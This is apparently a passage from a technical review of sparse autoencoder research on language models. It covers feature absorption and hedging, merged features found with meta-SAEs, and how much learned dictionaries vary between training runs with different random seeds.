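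Google DeepMind has since used a Matryoshka loss for the SAEs it released for the Gemma 3 models, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features*. Shi and colleagues note that in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, except in Matryoshka SAEs. But they point out that this improvement was measured on first letters. In experiments on board games, where researchers know the true properties, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other architectures.

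The small inner dictionaries have a problem of their own, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe. A dictionary too narrow to have a feature for both parent and child can reduce its error by mixing some of the child into the parent feature. We can calculate how much in the running example. If the only feature points at an angle θ from p towards c, the average squared length it recovers is

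0.20 cos²θ + 0.05 (cos θ + sin θ)²

This is largest when tan 2θ = 0.5, or θ ≈ 13°, where the feature's component along the child is about 0.24 times its component along the parent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with one feature on data with these frequencies and found a ratio of about a quarter. They call the effect hedging. It is worst in narrow dictionaries, so training a narrower SAE to avoid absorption only replaces absorption with hedging. In a Matryoshka SAE, the feature labeled "starts with S" may correctly fire on "short", but its direction may also contain a little of "short" and of other words.

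Absorption adds a negative component of the child to the parent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive one, so the two can partly cancel. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs that gave each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on most measures, including sparse probing. However, no single set of weights balances the two effects for every feature, because the right balance depends on how often each parent and child occur together.

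### Later remedies and a theory of families

Jin and colleagues tried to reduce absorption without nested dictionaries. Their method, C2R, processes a whole batch of inputs at once. It finds each feature's nearest neighbour by decoder direction and penalizes the pair in proportion to their squared cosine similarity. Separate features for p and c are at right angles, so they get no penalty, but the absorbed pair, p and (p + c)/√2, is penalized because its squared cosine similarity is 0.5. In tests on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features, C2R reduced absorption without worsening the reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs still had less absorption, but they lost more accuracy. C2R's mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they examined. Jin and colleagues also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features that have similar directions.

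*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each child feature has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent fires, so a "short" feature under "starts with S" could no longer fire in its place. This rule does not guarantee that the two features are related. In one of their dictionaries, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" fired weakly on political words, so a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" passed as its child. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. With both conditions, their SAEs matched or outperformed Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting in the main comparison.

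Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, offer a theory and a way of testing it instead of a new remedy. They use "absorption" for something different, the collapse of a whole family of concepts into its shared direction, so that a dictionary has "fruit" but no "apple" or "banana". In their model, each child is the parent direction plus a part of its own with length α, and k children are present at once. Using a separate feature for each child costs λk in sparsity and leaves no error. Using only the parent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

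λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

The threshold is λ = 1 with two children present and α² = 0.5, for instance, but it is infinite with one child. This kind of collapse is therefore never favored in the first-letter task, where each token is a single word, and a low score on one kind of absorption is weak evidence about the other. Zhang and colleagues also argue that Matryoshka training lowers the threshold to α², assuming the smallest dictionary contains the parent direction. If so, the nesting that protects "starts with S" could make it easier for a dictionary to drop the details that distinguish one fruit from another.

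Zhang and colleagues' formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings, although this test compared losses directly. The SAEs they trained came close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. To test real dictionaries, they used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Their preregistered measure depended mostly on family size, so they developed another on one set of families and fixed it before testing it on new ones. The predicted relation held in the new families, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Adding a family's parent direction to the model's activation vectors at layer 6 made words for the parent category more likely, but adding a child's direction had the same median effect. The experiment supports a shared "fruit" direction that affects the output, but gives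 no reason to attach the label to one particular feature in the family.

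## Merged features: an "Einstein" feature built from other concepts

Splitting and absorption both leave a feature narrower than its label. A feature can also combine several concepts that a smaller dictionary keeps apart, and such features are evidence against the hope that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's "true features". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) divide that hope into three conditions: a set of units must be unique (there is only one such set), complete (it includes every feature needed to explain the network) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller parts). They call units that meet all three conditions canonical. They tested completeness by moving features between dictionaries, and atomicity by training an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE.

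### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8, doubling the width each time from 768 features to 98,304. They then took a single feature from a wider SAE, with its encoder and decoder directions, and added its contribution to a narrower SAE's reconstruction, a method they call stitching.

An added feature is novel if it lowers the reconstruction error, because it supplies something the narrow dictionary lacked, and redundant if it raises the error. Suppose the narrow dictionary already reconstructs an activation vector u of length 1 perfectly. Adding a second feature for u turns the reconstruction into 2u and raises the squared error from 0 to 1. A redundant feature therefore has to replace its counterparts in the narrow dictionary.

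Testing every combination of features would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues instead compared each decoder direction in the wider dictionary with all those in the narrower one. They classed a feature as novel if its highest cosine similarity was below 0.7, and as redundant otherwise. Features below this threshold tended to lower the error when added one at a time. The threshold that worked for two *Gemma Scope* dictionaries was 0.4, so 0.7 is specific to these GPT-2 dictionaries.

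By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the wider dictionary have no counterpart in the narrow one. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours among the narrow dictionary's 768 features have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Where this feature fires, the narrow dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wider dictionary's error is only 0.29 higher. Adding all the novel features to the narrow dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%. The narrow dictionary therefore misses some information altogether instead of describing it coarsely. An earlier workshop paper, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, reports the same two kinds of feature in Pythia-410M, another small language model.

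Swapping in the redundant features almost always lowered the L0, so the wider dictionary represents much the same information with fewer active features. Ordinary splitting accounts for some of this, but a single feature in the wider dictionary was sometimes close to several in the narrower one, which suggests that it combines them.

### Six basic features or nine combined ones

Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A model represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so two features fire on every input. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one fires.

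If each colour and shape has a direction of length 1, and all these directions are at right angles, the arithmetic is the same as for "short" under absorption, so the sparsity penalty is lower for one combined feature than for two basic ones. The three extra features in the larger dictionary add no information.

Neither concept here includes the other, unlike in absorption. "Blue" splits into three features, "square" splits into three, and "blue square" belongs to both groups. An auditor looking for "blue" has to combine three features, as after an ordinary split. If the training text contained no green triangles, nothing in training would lead the SAE to learn a feature for them, although the six basic features would cover them without extra training.

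The 0.7 threshold can misclassify a combination of existing features as novel. The "blue square" direction has a cosine similarity of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with each of its two parts, so it only just counts as redundant. A feature made of three equal parts at right angles has a similarity of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though it adds nothing. The count of 657 may therefore include some combinations. The drop in error when Leask and colleagues added the novel features is better evidence of incompleteness than the count.

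### Meta-SAEs and the parts of "Einstein"

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) introduced the meta-SAE in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* to look for combinations directly. A meta-SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activation vectors. It rewrites each direction as a sum of a few meta-features. Leask and colleagues describe a version trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-features, with about four active per direction, and explained 55% of the variance.

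The dictionary has a feature that fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE breaks this feature's direction down into science and scientists (with a strength of 0.31), prominent figures (0.30), astronomy (0.25), German names and words (0.21), electricity and energy (0.20), and words starting with a capital E (0.19). Bussmann and colleagues note that the physics part concerns electricity rather than relativity or quantum mechanics, which are rarer in text. Similarly, the "Rugby" feature breaks down into sports, words starting with R and references to Ireland, and the "Android" feature into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Ireland and California are associated with these words but would not appear in their definitions.

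Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's meta-features and asking it to pick that feature's label from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options came from randomly chosen features, so a rough match of topic was often enough to find the right one. Readable labels are also weak evidence about a model's structure in general. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that scores of this kind do not separate a trained model from one with random weights.

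Narrower dictionaries provide better evidence that the parts are not just an artifact of the meta-SAE. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-feature's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE of similar width and retrained only the encoder. The meta-SAE still reconstructed the decoder directions almost as well as before. So "Einstein" in a wide dictionary looks roughly like a sum of features that a narrow dictionary has separately.

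Stitching, however, would class the Einstein feature as novel, because its highest cosine similarity with any feature in the 3,072-feature dictionary is 0.39, below the 0.7 threshold. That is about what we would expect of a vector with six equal parts (1/√6 ≈ 0.41). The two methods need not contradict each other, because the decomposition is incomplete. If the six meta-features were at right angles, their strengths would account for only about 37% of the squared length of the Einstein direction. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder may include something unique to Einstein, or may break down further.

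### Does the model compose Einstein?

A direction that decomposes neatly has at least two possible explanations. The model may have no separate property for Einstein and represent him only as a combination of properties such as "scientist", "German" and "famous". Or it may have an Einstein property and activate the others alongside it. Let e, g and s be the directions for the Einstein, "German" and "scientist" properties. If the model always adds g and s when it adds e, every activation vector for Einstein contains e + g + s, and the sparsest dictionary covers all three with one feature. Bussmann and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, in which thinking about Einstein entails thinking about Germans and physicists.

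The meta-SAE can't show which of these accounts is right, because its only inputs are decoder directions, which don't include how often each feature fires or what the model does afterwards. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that even the activation vectors are not enough. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe patterns in the vectors, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. In its example, a layer represents red and blue squares and circles. If later layers use colour and shape independently, those two are the model's features, and an SAE that learns "blue square" has combined them. If later layers instead respond specifically to blue squares, the combined feature is the right one, even though the activation vectors could be identical to those in the first case.

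Each description could be right for a different part of the same model. One computation might use the whole Einstein direction to retrieve the theory of relativity, while another uses only the German part to predict a German place name. A dictionary that lists only the whole direction or only its parts would then describe one computation well and the other badly.

A commenter on Bussmann and colleagues' post raised a more basic objection, that a small and somewhat inaccurate meta-SAE might be trainable even on an ideal dictionary. A co-author replied that an ideal dictionary's features would have no shared structure for a meta-SAE to find. A rough calculation partly supports this reply. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activation space, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random vector. Training the directions would raise this figure, but the meta-SAE's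 55% suggests considerable shared structure. But splitting also produces shared structure, because split features lie close together.

Interventions provide more direct evidence. The 49,152-feature dictionary has one feature for Tokyo and one for Paris. When Bussmann and colleagues switched off the Tokyo feature and activated the Paris feature in sentences about Tokyo, GPT-2's predictions shifted towards France, French, Europe and the euro. They then edited the Tokyo direction by removing three of its meta-features and adding a Paris meta-feature for features typical of words in Romance languages. The predictions now shifted towards French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia. The meta-features therefore have partly separate effects on the output.

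But the separation was weak, with Japan's log-probability lead over France falling from 5.8 to 1.0. The experiment covered only three cities, and Bussmann and colleagues found the successful edits by trying all combinations of meta-features. One edit moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-feature for words ending in "-us", which they could not explain satisfactorily. The results show that parts of a direction can act separately, but not whether the model also has a property for the whole city.

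Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turned the diagnosis into a training method, while accepting that "Einstein" may still deserve a feature of its own. Levinson trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalized the SAE for directions that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. For a decoder direction d and its reconstruction d̂, the penalty is

p = exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

It is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and approaches 0 as the error grows, at a rate set by σ². On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between the firing of different features by 7.5% and raised the average label score from 0.230 to 0.248, but it also increased the reconstruction error by 9.3%. An ordinary SAE had one feature for both senses of "too", while the new one had separate features for "excessively" and "also". The gain is less clear for individual labels, since the original "too" feature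 had a label score of 0.73 and its replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17.

With the strongest penalty, feature activations became more correlated with each other, and the error rose by 13% to 20%. Levinson attributes this to the penalty separating directions whose shared parts reflect real structure in the data. If so, how easily a direction decomposes is a poor guide to which features to break up.

### Merging in a dictionary that is too narrow

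Combined features like "blue square" appear when a dictionary has more features than it needs, but concepts also merge when it has too few. This second kind of merging is feature hedging, described above as a side effect of Matryoshka training. It requires only that two properties are correlated and that one of them has no feature. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which comes from the sparsity penalty.

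A small calculation shows how it works. Suppose an SAE has one feature, which fires exactly when property A is present, and no feature for property B. The decoder bias, which is part of every reconstruction, settles at the average amount of B when A is absent. To minimize the squared error, the feature's decoder direction must then contain A plus a component of B equal to

P(B | A) − P(B | not A)

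If B occurs on 20% of inputs whether or not A is present, the feature contains none of B. If B occurs on 20% of inputs with A and 10% of inputs without A, the feature contains +0.1 of B. If those percentages are reversed, it contains −0.1 of B.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained one-feature SAEs with these frequencies and found the same pattern of no mixing, positive mixing and negative mixing. A strong L1 penalty removed the positive mixing but did not help with the negative mixing. It removed the positive mixing because a feature that also responds to B fires more often. An SAE with two features learned both properties correctly in either case.

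They then looked for hedging in a real model by adding features to a trained SAE and training it further. If an old feature's decoder direction included part of a concept that now has its own feature, it should lose that part. They added one feature to an SAE with 8,192 features on Gemma 2 2B, and it learned to fire on CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old feature whose decoder lost the most of the new feature's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. In a larger test, they added 64 features at a time and subtracted the change expected from random directions. Hedging fell steeply as the SAEs got wider but was still above zero at 65,536 features, the widest they tested.

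### Merging at the wrong sparsity

A dictionary can have enough features and still merge concepts if too few are allowed to fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used artificial data with five properties, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. The first property was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with five features and an L0 of 2 recovered all five properties. At an L0 of 1.8, the features for the other four each picked up some of the first, even though training started from the correct dictionary. When the correlation was negative, they each picked up a negative amount of the first property.

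The cause resembles hedging. When the SAE must leave out a property that is present, the features that fire can reduce the error by including the amount of that property that usually occurs with them. For example, a French poetry feature in a language model might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter". Strengthening such a feature to test its label would change both concepts.

In a larger experiment with 50 properties, of which 11 were present on average, an L0 of 5 corrupted every feature. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many features correct. At an L0 of 5, the correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, while the trained dictionary, with its mixed features, had 2.73. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their error at a given L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Raising the L0 late in training did not fully repair the features, but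 starting too high and lowering it did.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for an SAE trained on a real language model, or whether there is a single one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it indirectly from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Mixing should raise this average, because features that absorb the same correlated concepts become more alike. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probes on the features also performed best near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. However, the curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range, so the measure is better for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.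 This is consistent with the first-letter tests, where the best L0 differed from letter to letter.

Some of the merging in the Einstein case could come from the sparsity setting, because the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues used have an L0 of only 35 to 44, though the right value for GPT-2 small may be lower than for the newer models. In the coloured-shapes example, training a TopK SAE with k = 2 doesn't favour the nine combined features, since two features can fire without a penalty. It doesn't favour the six basic features either if the dictionary has room for nine. A higher L0 can therefore remove the pressure to merge without guaranteeing that the SAE learns the model's own units.

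### Choosing a width for the task

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique, complete and atomic dictionary, and that researchers should try several widths and choose the one that suits their task. When they used single features to detect known properties in eight datasets, the effect of width on accuracy varied by dataset. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their experiments covered only two language models and no dictionaries as large as the one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Their methods do not identify the canonical units or the right width. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory of atomic features is a more optimistic answer to the same question.

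Trying several widths works well when the researcher can measure success, such as when detecting a known property. It helps less when an auditor wants to know whether "Einstein" or "deception" is a unit in the model, because the width that best detects a concept may not match how the model divides it. The Apollo Research essay therefore recommends using more information than one layer's activation vectors contain, such as the model's weights or how later layers use those vectors.

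## Two training runs that differ only in their random seed

Two training runs produce different dictionaries even when the width, the sparsity and the training text are fixed. The loss of an SAE has many local minima, and the random starting weights influence which one training reaches. If a feature labelled "deception" appears in one run but not in the next, an auditor needs to know whether the second run missed something or the first run divided the activation vectors arbitrarily.

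### Matching features one to one

The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 12 of one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 of another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

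They first trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. (An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately.) Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features by the 0.7 rule. Feature pairs fell into two groups, close matches and pairs with little in common. The share fell to 30% in a larger test that used SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

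Comparing more runs yields matches for some of the unmatched features, but each added run yields fewer new matches. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. The curve that best fitted the decline in the unmatched share levelled off above zero.

Some of the unmatched features have good labels. One is labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label scores 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other run has a similarity to it of only 0.10 and a label about characters embedded in longer words. Shared features had better labels on average, but a high score for one label doesn't show that another run would contain the feature.

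Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in *Gemma Scope* started from the same seed. Similar features in two of those SAEs may therefore partly reflect the shared seed.

### Why another group reports 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that much higher agreement is possible. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and used the Hungarian algorithm to match the decoder directions. For TopK SAEs, the matched pairs had an average similarity of 0.80.

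This figure and the 42% measure different things. If 60% of the pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the other 40% have 0.55, the average is 0.79, but only 60% of the features pass a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to agree, and their dictionary was twice as wide.

The rest of the gap probably comes from tuning. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the ones with the highest agreement. Their dictionaries seem more alike, since 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Researchers can therefore reach 0.80 by selecting for consistency, but otherwise get a result closer to 42%.

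Agreement also depended on how often a feature fired. Features that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. For an auditor, this means that a feature for a rare kind of deception is less likely to recur than one for a common word. Matched features with higher similarity also tended to have labels closer in meaning. A language model rated how alike the labels were on a scale from 1 to 10, and pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

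Song and colleagues adapted a theorem on when a sparse dictionary is unique. They also used artificial data to show that two runs can disagree even when both are nearly right. With 80 true properties and 160 features, the learned dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true directions but only 0.77 to each other. The spare features allow several learned directions to fit the same property about equally well, and each run ends up with a different selection. With 800 properties and only 80 features, similarity was 0.75 to the true directions and 0.60 between runs.

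### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Two or three runs can show how much of a dictionary recurs, but they say little about any one feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, differing only in their starting weights. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7:

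reappearance rate = runs with a match / 95

The average rate was about 0.75. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few lay in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They found that 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. That 10% is far below the 35% of features that were unmatched on Pythia-160M, probably in part because this matching rule does not use the encoder and the dictionary is half as wide. Requiring one-to-one matches makes little difference, since the Hungarian algorithm gave almost the same set of matched features.

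To test whether stable or unstable features matter more, the researchers set randomly chosen features from each group to zero. Unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still changed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions only slightly, while removing the stable ones did much more harm.

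The two groups also get different kinds of label. Unstable features tend to have labels about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while stable ones more often have labels about phrases or grammatical roles, such as "no longer" and its usual continuations. The word "substring" appears in 39% of unstable features' labels and 11% of stable features' labels, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the unstable and 32% of the stable. GPT-5 told the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100. There are exceptions, such as a stable feature that responds to words starting with L, much like the spelling features in the absorption experiments.

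Stability across seeds provides information that label scores do not. In a control experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, although some features still had high-scoring labels. Stability therefore depends on what the model has learned, but it does not show that the model uses each stable feature as a unit. All the runs use the same loss function and training text, so a split or an absorbed exception that lowers the loss can recur in every run.

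### Rotated features in a shared subspace

A feature found in one run can be missing from another because the second run learned nothing in that region of activation space, or because it covered the region with different directions.

Suppose that part of the activation vectors lies in a three-dimensional subspace and is spread equally in all directions there. One dictionary covers the subspace with the axes e₁, e₂ and e₃ and their opposites, since features can't have negative strengths. A second dictionary uses a rotated set of axes. The data look the same after any rotation, so both dictionaries have the same average error and the same sparsity, and the loss gives no reason to prefer either. If one of the rotated axes is

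r = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/√3

then its cosine similarity with each of the old axes is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. By the 0.7 rule, r is missing from the first dictionary, even though that dictionary can reconstruct it perfectly. The other two rotated axes could be (e₁ − e₂)/√2 and (e₁ + e₂ − 2e₃)/√6. Their best similarities are 0.71 and 0.82, so they count as shared, although the same rotation produced all three.

The axis r is the worst case in three dimensions, where a randomly rotated axis would have a match about 90% of the time. In a ten-dimensional subspace, it would have a match only about one time in six. Rotation can therefore explain a lot of instability only if the symmetric subspaces have many dimensions. Continuous properties could have a similar effect, because another run could place the arcs that Michaud and colleagues found at different positions on the circle.

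Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of such shared subspaces in GPT-2. They measured the effective rank of the stable and unstable features separately, which is roughly the number of dimensions that each group's decoder directions spread over. It was about 80% of the 768 dimensions for stable features and 59% to 65%, or 450 to 500 dimensions, for unstable ones. The main directions of the unstable features in one run also accounted well for the unstable features in other runs. But even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a fixed subspace of that size, so the overlap between runs is less striking than the word "subspace" suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues present rotation as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it accounts for every unstable feature.

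They also tested the idea on artificial data with 100 properties in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Features for the other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotation of the learned features within the plane is unlikely to explain the low rate by itself, because every direction in a plane is within 45° of one of two perpendicular axes or their opposites, which corresponds to a similarity of at least 0.71. The SAEs probably also left parts of the plane uncovered or mixed in directions from outside it.

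If rotation is the cause, an unstable label such as "the substring 'Tor'" reflects one of many equally good ways to divide a region that the model does use. Matching single features cannot detect this, which is one reason *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) also compares groups of features and whole dictionaries.

### Important features that do not recur

Removing random groups of unstable features did little damage, but a few individual ones can have very large effects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks features by how much the model's next-word predictions worsen when each one alone is set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

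The cause is a property of the model's activation vectors. In many language models, a few entries become extremely large on certain tokens, which affects where the model directs its attention. As a result, a single direction v accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models tested. An SAE can reconstruct v with one feature, or with a pair such as

(v + w)/√2 and (v − w)/√2

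where w has length 1 and is at right angles to v. When both features fire equally, the w parts cancel. Any such w works, so each run can settle on a different one. If two runs use w and w′, and these are also at right angles, then (v + w)/√2 and (v + w′)/√2 have a similarity of only 0.5.

The cancellation also explains why these features seem important. Setting one of the pair to zero leaves some w uncancelled, which adds a component that was never in the model's activation vector. In tests on four models, removing only the part of the feature outside v caused 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. A large ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents something the model uses, unless the feature recurs in other runs.

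These findings are compatible with the masking experiment. The features that jointly reconstruct v make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so a random sample contains few of them. Across whole dictionaries, importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated.

A penalty on feature strengths removes most of the problem. It favors a single feature because reconstructing v at length 1 takes a total strength of 1 with one feature and √2 ≈ 1.41 with the pair. TopK has no such penalty, so it treats the two alike. Adding the penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 features that recur from 6% to 95%, and changed sparsity and the reconstruction of everything outside v by less than 1%. Removing v from the activation vectors before training and adding it back to the reconstruction also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. But across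 the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% of features recurred between runs, so most of the seed dependence has other causes.

### How the settings change the overlap

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and in TopK SAEs with a larger k, and more overlap after longer training. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, because absorption gets worse at low k and with longer training, both conditions in which the overlap was higher.

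Later work confirms that features become less stable as k increases. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share rose from 5% at k = 32 to 12% at k = 80. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, whose activation vectors have 512 entries. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs. The stable share was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the features never fired, and only about 16% of the rest were stable. A code that uses 256 features to describe 512 numbers is barely sparse, so many different dictionaries can probably fit the data about equally well.

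The lowest k is not necessarily the best choice. If k is too low, the loss favours features that mix correlated properties, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed, so several runs could agree on the same wrong features. Song and colleagues also found that agreement between runs fell when k was too small or too large.

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

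An SAE's reconstructions stop improving much earlier in training than its features stop changing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that passed the strict 0.7 rule was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. But at 25 million tokens, the model predicted text almost as well with the SAE's reconstruction as with the reference SAE's. A researcher who stops training when the error stops falling may therefore label features that more data would change. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights, so runs with different seeds might agree even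 less.

The evidence on architecture is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more consistent than TopK SAEs, and the GPT-2 experiments agree:

| SAE type | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3.4% | 88% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 9.8% | 89% |

The more stable SAE types explain less of the variance. Song and colleagues found the opposite order of stability, with TopK more consistent than ReLU. Their ReLU SAE had many features that rarely fired, which lowered the average consistency across the whole dictionary. The ranking may therefore depend on how a comparison treats rare features.

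### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs to check one label takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues tried to predict a feature's stability from six statistics of a single run, including how often it fires, how strongly it fires and how much it reduces the reconstruction error. Their classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87, meaning it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. Firing frequency alone reached 0.61.

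The best single predictor, at 0.82, was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more room for rotation.

To test whether a crowded feature might pass the 0.7 threshold only because some unrelated direction happened to be nearby, they compared when the matched features fired. The median correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matched features fire on nearly the same inputs. This check covers only the features that recur, so it doesn't show whether rotation explains the ones that don't. Splitting is one possible reason for the effect of crowding, since some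 crowded regions may be families of split features, and the loss may favour the same split in every run.

A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-160M as one trained on Pythia-160M itself. On GPT-2, it scored 0.77 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for the new model, but without rescaling it scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing. The classifier could help an auditor decide which labels to check first, at least for TopK SAEs on small models. The test was somewhat easier than real use because it excluded features that recurred in only some runs.

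These runs also used the same data order, as did those by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. Two research groups that trained SAEs independently would use different orders and often different text, so their dictionaries would probably have less in common than the dictionaries from these runs.

### Remedies and their costs

Several methods make dictionaries more consistent by restricting what an SAE can learn. In an archetypal SAE, which Fel and colleagues proposed for vision models, each decoder direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, so it lies within their convex hull. However, Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on language-model activations.

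Weight regularization penalizes large weights in the SAE. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested a squared (L2) penalty in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The strictly shared fraction of live features rose from under 2% to about 35%. Strengthening a feature to steer the model's output towards its label worked in 13% of attempts, up from 6%. But about 90% of the features died, leaving around 1,700 of 16,384 in one dictionary, and only 185 of 300 sampled survivors received a valid label. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective width, in which case training a narrower SAE might do nearly as well.

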